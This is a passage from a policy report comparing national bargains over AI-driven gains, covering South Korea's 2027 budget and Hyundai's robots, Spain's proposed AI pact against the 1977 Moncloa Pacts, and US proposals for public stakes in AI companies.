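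### The "national dividend" and the 2027 budget

The state collects part of the gains from the boom through taxes, and a presidential official proposed using AI-related tax revenue to pay a "national dividend". Residents could have benefited without working at a chipmaker or belonging to a union.

The government chose other uses for the money. In July it planned a new fund for the tax windfall (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*). Later that month it agreed with the ruling party to invest the extra revenue in young people and the regions (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gov't, ruling party agree to strategically reinvest fund into youth, regional development*).

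President Lee presented the plan to parliament on 2 November. The proposed fund would hold 162 trillion won, about 3.1 million won per resident (Yi 2026, *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget*). Its four priorities were young people, new sources of growth, regional economies, and education and skills. A payment to every resident was not among them. The main opposition party protested against the fund and the rising national debt.

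The president called the 2027 budget a "growth-sharing budget" and said it would counter growth that leaves some industries and regions behind (Ji, 2026, *Record 2027 budget aims at 'growth for all'*). It raises the income benchmark for about 60 welfare programmes by a record 6.7%, and eligible people will receive major benefits without having to apply. It also includes 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres, nearly double the 2026 amount, so some public money will go back into the industry that is already booming.

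On 2 December the National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won, 13.3% more than this year's. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the tax windfall may disappear from 2029. Samsung's profit threshold halves that year, which suggests that the company and the union also expected profits to fall.

Lee's choice is defensible. Targeted welfare can do more for a poor household than an equal payment to everyone, and a dividend that depended on chip profits could have vanished after two years unless the state had invested the money in a public wealth fund. But people would have noticed a yearly payment more than spending programmes, so it would have been harder to take away, as Medicare has been in Australia. Parliament could fund either policy without the consent of the unions or the chipmakers.

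### Hyundai's robots

At Hyundai Motor, AI threatens to reduce the need for workers. The group plans to use about 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots in Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide over the next few years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). In June, the union was preparing to use the threat of a strike to win job protection against the robots (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

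Hyundai workers went on strike in July. Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won’t Strike, So Hyundai’s Workers Did It First* (2026) presented the walkout as a protest against robots, but Hyundai said the union's current demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first robots would start work in 2028, only at its American plant, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The two sides settled in August, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026).

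A strike can be about both pay and robots, and the union has good reason to raise the issue of robots two years early. It can still stop production, but robots would weaken that threat, so a job guarantee will probably be harder to win in 2030 than in 2026. Hyundai workers also know the risk of having no guarantee, since their company was among the first to lay people off after the 1998 accord.

The union's difficulty is that Hyundai will use the robots first in the United States. Its members can try to keep robots out of South Korean factories, but they cannot stop Hyundai from learning to build cars with them in Georgia and later moving production there. The group's robot training centre in Georgia was in full operation by late September, about a month after the settlement.

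## Spain, 2026: a government seeks a national pact on AI

Spain's government proposed national bargaining over AI, whereas South Korean unions bargained over AI profits company by company. Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, wanted talks with employers and unions to begin in October 2026. On 5 October he called an early election, which the conservative People's Party (PP) won on 29 November. There is no evidence of a signed agreement, and it is unclear whether the three sides ever met to negotiate one.

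### What the government proposed

Carlos Cuerpo, the deputy prime minister and economy minister, announced the proposed pact on 2 September at a meeting of Ametic, the technology employers' association. Negotiations between the government, unions and employers would start "in the coming weeks", according to El Español's *El Gobierno negociará con sindicatos y patronal un "gran pacto nacional"* (2026). *El pacto nacional de IA suena bien en Santander* (2026), from the technology blog TIC's en la Web, gives the fullest account of the agenda: jobs, taxation, digital rights, the sharing of AI's benefits, and technological sovereignty (relying less on foreign suppliers). Experts and representatives of health care, education, industry and civil society would join later.

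One headline collected in Crónica Central's *Sánchez convocará a patronal y sindicatos para pactar un acuerdo nacional* (2026) quotes the aim as "repartir los beneficios" of AI. *Beneficios* can mean either "benefits" or "profits". An agreement to share profits would cost owners money, but one to share benefits could consist mostly of training courses. The reported agenda was compatible with either, since it included taxation but specified no tax rate, profit share or public wealth fund.

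On 21 September Sánchez presented a broader programme called IA360. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026), a statement from the prime minister's office, describes it as a set of actions for the next 12 months. TIC's en la Web's *IA360 promete un contrato social con la IA* (2026) divides it into four parts: infrastructure such as data centres, adoption of AI by companies, governance, and a "social contract" with employers, unions and political parties. The plan also included observatories to monitor the labour market and talks in individual industries.

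By then the emphasis had moved from sharing gains to managing risks. Barrionuevo (2026) reported in *Sánchez carga contra los tecnoligarcas y anuncia un pacto de país* that the October talks were to negotiate guarantees for workers as their jobs changed. Sánchez attacked "tecnoligarcas", the owners of big technology companies, and said that self-regulation did not work. Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sánchez convocará a sindicatos y empresarios en octubre* that schools and vocational colleges would teach responsible use of AI.

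The largest sum announced that day was for businesses. Europa Press' *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones* (2026) reported a €600 million voucher scheme to help small firms and the self-employed adopt AI. That is about €12 per resident, or less than €200 for each of Spain's more than three million small firms and self-employed people. Firms would qualify by reaching milestones in adopting the technology. The government offered the money before employers had agreed to anything. It could have asked them to consult or retrain their staff in return, which would have given them a reason to negotiate.

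The unions' side of the bargain is less obvious. In most of the earlier pacts they agreed to wage restraint, which helps bring down inflation, but that was not mainly what Sánchez was after. He wanted more than half of Spanish companies to use AI by 2030, and unions could make that easier or harder. Only about one employee in eight belongs to a union, but Spanish industry agreements bind every employer in the industry and cover roughly four employees in five. A rule on AI that the unions won in those agreements would reach most of the workforce.

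CCOO, one of Spain's two main union federations, has a list of bargaining topics on its website. The list is not a response to the pact, but it gives some indication of what unions might have asked for. It puts AI under both workplace safety and the digital transition, next to training, consultation and compliance with European rules. These are the usual subjects of talks about technology at work, and a union could win all of them without changing who receives the profits.

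### An election instead of talks

Sánchez's Socialists had 121 of the 350 seats in the lower house and their left-wing partner, Sumar, had 26, which left the government 29 short of a majority. On 2 October the PP, the far-right party Vox and the Catalan conservatives of Junts voted down two government decrees on housing, according to Xinhua's *Spanish PM calls early general election in November* (2026). Sánchez announced the election three days later and dissolved parliament.

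Any part of an AI pact that needed a law would have faced the same three parties. In September 2025 they had defeated in parliament an agreement between the government and the unions to shorten the working week to 37.5 hours, which employers had refused to sign. Employers' consent had not guaranteed success either. In 2021 the government, unions and employers all signed a labour law reform that limited temporary contracts, but it passed by a single vote, and only because a PP member voted for it by mistake.

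The government now has even less to offer, because Sánchez remains only as caretaker and Spanish law prevents a caretaker government from sending parliament a budget or any other bill. The Straits Times' *Explainer-What happens now after Spain's general election?* (2026) gives the PP and Vox 186 seats together, ten more than a majority requires. According to Malagon's *El calendario de Feijóo hasta la investidura* (2026), the new parliament meets on 23 December, and the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, could become prime minister at the end of January. If no candidate wins a vote of confidence within two months of the first attempt, Spain will hold another election.

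The election is the most obvious reason there was no pact, but employers might have refused one anyway. They had been offered the voucher without conditions, and the government could not credibly promise them much else because it had been unable to pass its housing decrees.

### What the parties signed in 1977

Spain's best-known national bargain dealt with the problem of parliament by including the opposition. After the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, Spain held its first free election in over forty years in June 1977. Adolfo Suárez formed a centrist minority government, and prices were soon rising by more than 25% a year. In October he invited the leaders of the other parties to the Moncloa Palace, the prime minister's residence, where they negotiated an economic agreement and a political one.

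Under the Moncloa Pacts, pay rises for 1978 were based on the inflation the government expected rather than the past year's. This broke the kind of cycle that the British TUC's guidelines had kept going, in which pay rises followed past inflation. A company's wage bill could grow by about 20%, or 22% including promotions and seniority pay. Employers whose workers forced through larger rises could dismiss up to 5% of their staff. Inflation fell to about 16% during 1978, so pay kept up with prices for workers who received the full increase.

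In return, the parties promised fairer taxes and more spending on schools, pensions and unemployment benefits. Parliament passed a wealth tax that November and a general income tax the next year. The political agreement widened civil liberties while the same parties were drafting a constitution. The pacts did much less for employment. Unemployment rose from around 5% when the parties signed to over 20% in the mid-1980s.

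The Moncloa Pacts were not a social pact by the usual definition, because neither unions nor employers signed them. The unions had been legal for only six months and had not yet held workplace elections, so nobody knew how many workers each represented. The main employers' association, CEOE, was founded that summer. The political parties had won votes, and two of them had influence over the unions. The Communist Party was close to CCOO, which supported the pacts, and the Socialists were close to its rival UGT, which was more critical but did not lead a campaign against the pacts.

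The parties could also turn the terms into law and protect them from a change of government, since the likely successors had signed too. Even the right-wing People's Alliance, from which the PP grew, signed the economic agreement, although it rejected the political one. From 1980, unions and employers made their own series of national wage agreements, some with the government.

The IA360 plan included political parties in its social contract. But in October 2026 the PP had a strong reason to wait for an election it expected to win. In 1977 all the main parties feared that inflation and strikes might bring down the new democracy, but by October 2026 AI had not yet caused a crisis that the opposition would share the blame for.

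### Would the PP want a pact?

The PP has passed labour reforms both with and without the unions' agreement. José María Aznar became prime minister in 1996 without a majority. The following year, unions and employers agreed on a permanent contract with lower severance pay, meant to replace some temporary jobs, and his government put it into law. Mariano Rajoy had an absolute majority in 2012 and made dismissals easier by decree, without the unions' agreement. The unions called two general strikes that year, but the government kept the reform.

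This fits the pattern in Ireland and South Korea, where weak governments looked for partners and stronger ones could do without them. Feijóo's position is in between. With Vox he has a majority and does not need union support, but the two parties disagree on whether Vox should have ministers, and similar talks in the Spanish regions have often taken months. An agreement with employers and unions could give Feijóo some support independent of Vox. But Vox has little sympathy for such agreements. When it ran the employment department in the region of Castilla y León from 2022, it cut public funding for the unions and employers who took part in them.

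The outcome of the talks therefore depends more on the new government than on anything agreed in September. Unions and employers can still negotiate without the government. Their 2023 national agreement recommended pay rises and included principles for AI, such as human control over decisions and clear information for workers. But it was advice to those negotiating industry and company agreements, and neither side could offer the other a tax change or a new public benefit.

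### Forums in Singapore, Australia and Sweden

Other countries have chosen standing forums over a single large negotiation. Singapore has had a Tripartite Jobs Council since May 2026, Australia has a tripartite forum on AI, and Sweden has a labour market council on AI. Such forums can agree on advice, but it normally becomes binding only if a parliament or the parties to a collective agreement adopt it. Their potential impact depends a good deal on the rules around them.

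Spain already has one such rule. In 2021 the government, unions and employers agreed on a law about delivery riders, with a clause that applies to every industry. If an employer uses an algorithm or AI system that affects hiring or working conditions, it must tell its workers' elected representatives how the system reaches its decisions. The clause binds employers who never joined the talks, but it entitles workers only to information.

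Singapore has more experience with national pay advice. Its National Wages Council, which also brings together government, employers and unions, has issued guidelines since 1972. It has long encouraged firms to pay part of wages as a bonus that varies with profits, but employers need not follow this advice, and the bonus goes only to a firm's own staff. Singapore's unions have close ties to the governing party and rarely strike, so an employer that ignores the advice has little to fear from them.

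In Australia, awards require employers to consult workers about major changes in technology, but only after the employer has decided to make them. Microsoft's January 2026 agreement with Australian unions appears to follow its 2023 partnership with the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. In the 2023 partnership, Microsoft promised to brief unions on AI, listen to workers while developing products and cooperate on skills policy. Such promises may help unions prepare for changes, but they give unions no claim on Microsoft's earnings, and the company could stop cooperating without losing much.

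Swedish employers have stronger obligations. A 1970s law that gave unions a part in management decisions requires employers bound by a collective agreement to negotiate with the union before any major change, which can include a new AI system. If they fail to agree, the employer decides. A council on AI could help prepare another deal like the 2022 agreement on retraining, but that agreement did not address ownership.

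In all three countries, the binding rules mostly concern consultation and training, which would do little to share the gains if companies grew richer while employing fewer people.

### The companies that were not invited

Even a pact with strong terms on profits would have missed some of the largest earners, because the leading AI developers are American. CEOE represents employers in Spain and cannot make promises for OpenAI or Google. Their Spanish subsidiaries can join an employers' association, but a subsidiary does not decide what its parent does with its profits. Irish unions faced the same difficulty. TIC's en la Web complains that IA360 had no effective means of acting against developers based abroad, and that most small firms in Spain simply subscribe to their services.

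How much this matters depends on the price of AI. Suppose a Spanish insurer replaces €1 million a year of office work with an AI service that costs €200,000. The insurer gains €800,000, and a Spanish pact could make it share some of that with workers or the public. If the developer then raises its price to €700,000, the insurer's gain falls to €300,000. The other €500,000 goes to the developer abroad, while the number of jobs lost stays the same.

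The developers' absence would be a minor problem if competition between them kept prices down, because most of the gain would then stay with Spanish companies and their customers. It would be a serious problem if a few developers came to dominate the market. When a government pays small firms to adopt AI, some of the money will also go straight to foreign suppliers, and the firms will find it harder to refuse a price increase once they depend on the service.

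Spanish law can bind foreign companies without their consent. A bill the government presented in May included penalties for companies that put prohibited AI systems on the market (La Moncloa, 2026). The bill dealt with safety, and if it was still before parliament in October, it lapsed when Sánchez dissolved parliament. Since 2021 Spain has also taxed large digital companies at 3% of their Spanish revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. A 3% tax on AI services would raise €21,000 a year from the insurer's €700,000 subscription. That is small next to the €500,000 the insurer lost to the higher price, and the developer might pass the tax on to its customer.

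Data centres, which IA360 aimed to expand, give Spain somewhat more leverage because the government could attach conditions to a grid connection. But a company could build in Portugal or France instead, and the conditions would apply only to what it owns in Spain. Shares in the developers themselves are mostly subject to American law.

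## The United States, 2026: public ownership of AI companies without a labour pact

Congress could require American AI developers to hand over shares, which no Spanish pact could do. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to put half the shares of the largest AI companies into a public wealth fund. President Trump was already discussing smaller, voluntary stakes. Neither plan involves an agreement between unions and employers, and the country has few organisations that could make one.

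### Why nobody could sign a pact

About 10% of American employees belong to a union, and union contracts cover about 11%. In the private sector, only about 6% are members. Spain's membership rate is not much higher, but its industry agreements cover most of the workforce. An American union usually has to win over a majority of the workers at one workplace, and its contract then covers only that workplace.

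The AFL-CIO does not negotiate pay and cannot order its member unions to accept a national deal. The Teamsters and the largest teachers' union do not belong to it. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, lobby the government but do not bargain with unions on their members' behalf. A company could ignore any promise these groups made about profits.

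The National Accord of 1979, in which the Carter administration and the AFL-CIO agreed on how to fight inflation, was probably the closest the country has come to a peacetime pact. Employers did not sign it, and it ended when Carter lost office. Union density was then more than twice what it is now, and even under the boldest proposals to rebuild American unions, it would take years to return to that level.

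### Half of the shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax on any company with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI, paid in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50%. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, immediately halving each existing owner's stake. Meidner's share issues in Sweden would have taken decades to dilute owners that much. Whenever the company later issued shares, for instance to pay staff, it would owe the fund an equal number.

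The bill defines AI businesses broadly, to include large data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* therefore expects it to cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. Axios doubts that a large technology company could separate its AI business from the rest.

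Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could come from one party. One commissioner would represent labour, but the majority leader, not the unions, would choose the candidates for that seat. Employee representatives held a majority on each board of the Swedish funds of 1983.

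The commission would vote the fund's shares and name as many directors as the votes allowed. Its goals would include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, and its directors could pursue them even when they conflicted with the company's financial interests. Sanders said that commissioners could try to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Exactly half of the votes is normally enough to block a shareholder resolution but not to pass one. The fund would receive every class of share in proportion, so a founder whose special shares carried 60% of the votes would keep 30%.

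In August the bill still had only one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It is very unlikely to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when it would lapse. The public seems more receptive. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund.

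### What each resident would receive

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in the country more than $1,000. A more cautious payout of 4% would total $280 billion a year, or about $820 for each of 340 million residents.

The table applies the same 4% to smaller stakes. The single company in the last two rows is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading in November.

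| Public stake | Value of stake | Yearly payout at 4% | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $28 billion | $82 |
| Half of one company | $875 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5% of one company | $87.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $10 |

None of these sums would replace a wage. The largest is less than three weeks' full-time pay at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. To pay every resident $1,000 a month, the fund would need about $102 trillion, nearly fifteen times Sanders's estimate. AI companies might grow that much if AI took over most paid work, but they are far smaller now.

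Even the $820 would be hard to pay. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) pointed out in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. The commission could press companies to pay dividends, but a company pays them on every share. For the fund to receive $280 billion, the companies would have to pay out $560 billion, half of it to private shareholders. That is close to the nearly $600 billion of AI investment projected for the United States in 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026). Paying the public now could therefore mean much less AI investment and a smaller payout later.

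Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that the public could not lose money in a crash because it would not have bought the shares. He is right that the public would have no purchase money to lose, but people who relied on the payments would lose that income.

Residents would also have no vested claim to the money. The bill only authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, and Congress could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of paying it to residents.

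### What the companies and the White House offered

In April OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold shares in AI companies and in the wider economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents such proposals as ideas to start a conversation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but would not support a 50% stake.

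A month later, OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of its shares and wanted other developers to do the same. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, each resident would get about $82 a year.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to how severely AI disrupts the labour market. At 5% unemployment, the paper would extend publicly supported investment accounts to more people. For its worst case, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, Anthropic lists a universal basic income, public funds with stakes in AI, and part-ownership for workers, but says it is still researching these and is not ready to advocate any. Unemployment is a risky trigger for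 sharing gains because the labour share can fall even while unemployment is falling, as it did steeply in Ireland in the 1990s. Anthropic recognises this difficulty and advises governments to watch wages and the labour share as well.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that Trump has talked about voluntary stakes that would make Americans partners in AI, in contrast to Sanders's compulsory tax. His advisers disagreed about where to put the shares. Munis reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported a public fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that opened in July. The U.S. Department of the Treasury already accepts donations of publicly traded shares for these accounts. Shares in a child's own account would be a vested claim, and therefore much safer than a payment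 that Congress must approve every year. But an adult who lost a job to AI would get nothing from these accounts.

The government had already made 30 investment deals in other industries, worth $27 billion, since January 2025. Schena notes that the income from them goes back to the government and is not earmarked for any particular use. A stake in OpenAI on the same terms would add to federal revenue without entitling any resident to a payment.

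*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance, by contract, to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. One possible threshold is 1% of the world's total output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. A company might sign because the promise earns goodwill immediately and costs little while such profits are unlikely. The proposal has a commitment problem, because a company that earned so much would have the motive and the lawyers to escape the contract. No leading developer has announced signing such a contract.

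OpenAI once had a similar rule. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and assigned everything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. In 2025 it removed the caps and gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares instead. This replaced a claim on nearly all of the most extreme profits with a claim on about a quarter of them, though the exchange may still turn out well for the non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the change, were the public's only representatives.

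None of the 2026 proposals bound any company either. In late August the Congressional Research Service noted that, as of July, the White House had published no details of its plans. The public's only enforceable claim on AI profits was through ordinary taxes.

### Confiscation and pension savings

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The plan also faces a legal objection, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The bill calls the transfer a tax, which needs no compensation, but the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders may challenge it in court. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska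 built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

Sanders replies that AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of people without paying them, so the public has a claim to a share of the result. This is a good argument for some payment, but it does not explain why the public's share should be half, why chipmakers should owe it too, or why only Americans should collect it when much of the training material came from abroad.

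A higher tax on profits would carry less legal risk, since the federal government already taxes them at 21%. But shares have an advantage because their price includes profits that investors expect many years from now, and a later Congress cannot shrink the public's part by cutting a tax rate. Congress could still get rid of the shares, as the Bildt government did in Sweden.

Axios raises a different objection, that issuing so many new shares would hurt pension funds and people saving for retirement. Whether a saver loses depends on how much they own. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each resident. Because the tax takes half, someone with less than about $41,000 in the affected shares would lose less than the fund would hold for them. If AI businesses made up 40% of an index fund, a person could have about $103,000 in it and still break even, and a family of four could have about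 $412,000.

These figures assume that the share price does not fall for other reasons and that Congress distributes the public fund's income equally. If so, most Americans would gain, because a small minority owns most of the stock. A couple about to retire on $800,000 in the same index fund would lose about $160,000 in share value, and their part of the public fund would offset only about $41,000 of that loss. Sanders could exempt retirement accounts up to some limit, but the public fund would then be smaller.

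### Would a part-owner still regulate?

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but fear that ownership would tie the government to AI companies' profits. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* they argue that if Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia stake would double, so its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They point to Norway, where they believe dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

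The objection has support on the right as well. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the state would have a motive to never let these companies fail. DeHaven notes that the government also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. When the OpenAI talks became public, the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Giving the government a 5% stake could be a cheap way to influence such decisions. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the developers want insurance against regulation.

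As safeguards, the bill forbids bailouts, requires the commission to publish its votes, and bars commissioners from owning AI shares or working for an AI company for five years after they leave. But the payout would still follow the share price. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would also cut the yearly payout by $28 billion, or $82 a person, and people would complain to their members of Congress.

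Schneier and his co-author would rather tax the electricity that data centres use and have public institutions build AI models that compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model built by public researchers, which they admit does not seriously compete with the leading models on performance. Like public ownership, an energy tax would give the government an interest in the industry's growth. Ireland's government owns no part of Microsoft or Eli Lilly but relies heavily on the taxes they pay.

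How much a government depends on the revenue probably matters more than whether it comes from shares or taxes. A payout of $280 billion would be about 4% of federal spending, whereas Ireland gets a far larger part of its revenue from corporation tax. The danger would be moderate at first and grow with the fund. Spreading the investments across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce the danger, because the fund would lose less when Congress regulated a single developer.

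### Equal payments and Alaska's dividend

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects to equal payments because they ignore need. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, published in the journal *Democracy*, he would spend the money on jobs in care, education and counselling, and on a minimum standard of wages and services. He puts the cost of one such job at $75,000, so $280 billion would pay for about 3.7 million of them. To someone who had lost work to AI, one of these jobs would be worth far more than an equal payment of $820.

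Advocates of equal payments usually argue that a benefit has more political support when everyone receives it. Sperling answers that programmes can win much of that support by including the middle class. The best American evidence comes from Alaska, which has saved part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1976 and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, nearly six times what Sanders's fund would hold for each American.

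For decades the state paid the dividend according to a formula set by law. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to use some of the fund's earnings for the state budget. The price of oil collapsed in 2014, and Alaska, which has no income tax, ran a large deficit. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the formula did not bind the government, because the legislature had to approve the money annually. Since 2018 the legislature has drawn about 5% of the fund's value each year and argued over how to divide it between the dividend and public services.

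Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. A 5% draw on the fund would be about $6,100 per resident, so the dividend is now roughly a fifth of the draw. Alaskans also benefit from the services funded by the rest and from having no state income tax, although a household with little income gains less from low taxes than from a dividend.

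Public support has kept Alaska's dividend going for 44 years, but it didn't stop the state from cutting the amount when it needed the money. Congress could cut Sanders's payments in the same way, because it would have to approve them each year and already runs large deficits. If it kept the same share for the budget as Alaska does, the $820 payment would fall to about $160. The payments would also be less predictable than Alaska's, because the bill uses the fund's average value over one year instead of five, so a fall in AI share prices would reduce them almost immediately.

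### Voters without a bargaining agent

If Congress cut the payments, residents could respond only by voting, and the companies can spend heavily on the same elections. Sanders told reporters that AI companies had "a gun at our heads" because they could fund campaigns against any candidate who wanted to regulate them.

Residents would have little power as shareholders either. They could not sell their part of Sanders's fund, vote its shares or elect the commissioners. A Trump Account would give a child shares of their own, but too few to influence a company.

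Altman discussed the size of the public's stake with a senator, and his company discussed it with the White House. The senator and the White House can claim to speak for voters, but neither has to put the terms to voters, as Samsung's union did with its members. No organisation has the authority to refuse a 5% stake on residents' behalf, and residents have no way of jointly imposing financial losses on the companies to back up a refusal.

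## What separated the pacts that held from those that collapsed

The bargains between unions, employers and governments lasted from three days to half a century. A star in the table marks a sectional bargain.

| Bargain | Parties | What they traded | In force | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | LO and SAF, alongside Social Democratic governments | Industrial peace and wage restraint for full employment, with owners in control of firms | 1938–1990 | SAF left wage bargaining | The 1938 agreement and industry bargaining |
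| US West Coast docks* | ILWU and PMA | Consent to machines for a $29 million fund | 1960–66 | The payments ended on schedule | Employers' right to use labour-saving devices |
| Britain | Labour government and TUC | Pay restraint for union rights, price controls and subsidies | 1974–78 | The TUC rejected a 5% norm and Ford broke it | Child benefit and a workplace safety law |
| Spain | Government and opposition parties | Smaller pay rises for tax reform, social spending and civil liberties | 1977–78 | The pay terms expired | A general income tax |
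| Australia | Labor government and ACTU | Wage restraint for health care, tax cuts and pensions | 1983–96 | Labor lost an election | Medicare and superannuation |
| Ireland | Government, ICTU and employers | Small pay rises for income tax cuts | 1987–2009 | The government cut public pay and IBEC withdrew | Separate public-service deals |
| South Korea | Government, employers and two union federations | Easier layoffs for union rights and job-security spending | February 1998 | KCTU delegates rejected it after three days | The layoff law and teachers' unions |
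| US East Coast docks* | ILA and USMX | An end to the strike for higher pay and limits on automation | 2024–30 | Still in force | |
| Samsung* | Samsung and its union | No strike for a share of chip profits | 2026–35 | Still in force | |

A pact can hold in the sense that the parties keep to it or that its benefits continue after it ends, and one can happen without the other. Ireland's partnership lasted longer than Australia's Accord but left workers with nothing comparable to Australia's superannuation. Most comparative research is about whether the parties sign a pact and keep renewing it.

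### How much organisation a pact needs

Olson's theory predicts wage restraint from large confederations that can hold their members to a deal. Sweden's LO fits. Britain's TUC also fits, because it had the members but no control over them, and its pact collapsed. Ireland does not fit, because its union movement was almost as divided as Britain's, yet its pact lasted 22 years.

Colombo and colleagues used data on 21 rich countries from 1970 to 2005 to estimate how organisation and other conditions affected the probability that a country signed a pact in a given year. Both before and after 1989, pacts were more likely where the union confederation had more power over its member unions, for example through a joint strike fund. Pacts were also more likely where union agreements covered more workers, but less likely where a larger share of workers belonged to unions.

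The last two results look contradictory, since coverage and density are both signs of strong unions. The study's explanation is that a confederation whose agreements cover most workers can speak for them politically, so a government risks more by fighting it. In this account, high density gives even a moderate union a reason to act tough, and gives the government a reason to call its bluff. On this view, Spanish unions, which have few members but wide coverage, would be better partners than their membership suggests.

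*Reinterpreting social pacts* thus supports part of Olson's theory, but other researchers doubt that a pact needs a disciplined confederation. *Political economy della concertazione sociale* finds that the pacts of the 1990s did not rest on concentrated, hierarchical organisations and suggests that democratic votes among members had become more important. In *Corporatism*, Molina and Rhodes (2002) doubt that centralised organisations were ever essential outside Sweden and Austria.

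These views can be reconciled, because a pact holds only if members comply after their leaders sign it. A confederation can secure compliance by controlling strike funds, or by holding a vote whose losers accept the result, as Irish unions did. The TUC had neither control of strike funds nor such a vote when its members began to break the pay norm.

A united labour movement helps a pact last, but it may also make the pact harder to obtain. Ceron and Negri (2018) argue that governments are more willing to share decisions with unions that disagree among themselves, because a government that sets the agenda can divide them.

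Most of this research measures how well unions are organised, but employers' associations also have to hold their members to agreements. Austrian law requires nearly every private business to belong to the Economic Chamber and most employees to belong to the Chamber of Labour. An Austrian firm therefore cannot threaten to leave its chamber, as a Swedish engineering firm could threaten to leave SAF. Because the Economic Chamber negotiates most industry wage agreements, collective agreements cover about 98% of employees. Coverage stayed near that level even though union density fell from 60% in 1973 to 36% in 2000.

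Compulsory membership in Austria's chambers resembles Schmitter's state corporatism, but the chambers elect their leaders and can refuse an agreement. The law gives employers an organisation that can bind them, but that organisation may not agree to share profits.

### Do weak governments make pacts?

In *Policy Concertation in Europe*, Baccaro and Simoni (2008) used monthly reports on industrial relations to record whether governments in 15 countries invited unions and employers to negotiate wages or welfare policy between 1974 and 2003. In an average year, about 12 of the 15 governments did so on at least one of the two subjects. The share that invited them to negotiate wages fell from 83% in 1977 to 40% in 1995, then rose to 73% in 2003.

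They then examined four of the sharpest changes in policy. Ireland and Italy turned to negotiation when electorally weak governments faced unions that had lost members but could still obstruct a reform. Governments with comfortable majorities turned away from negotiation in Britain in 1979 and Austria in 2000.

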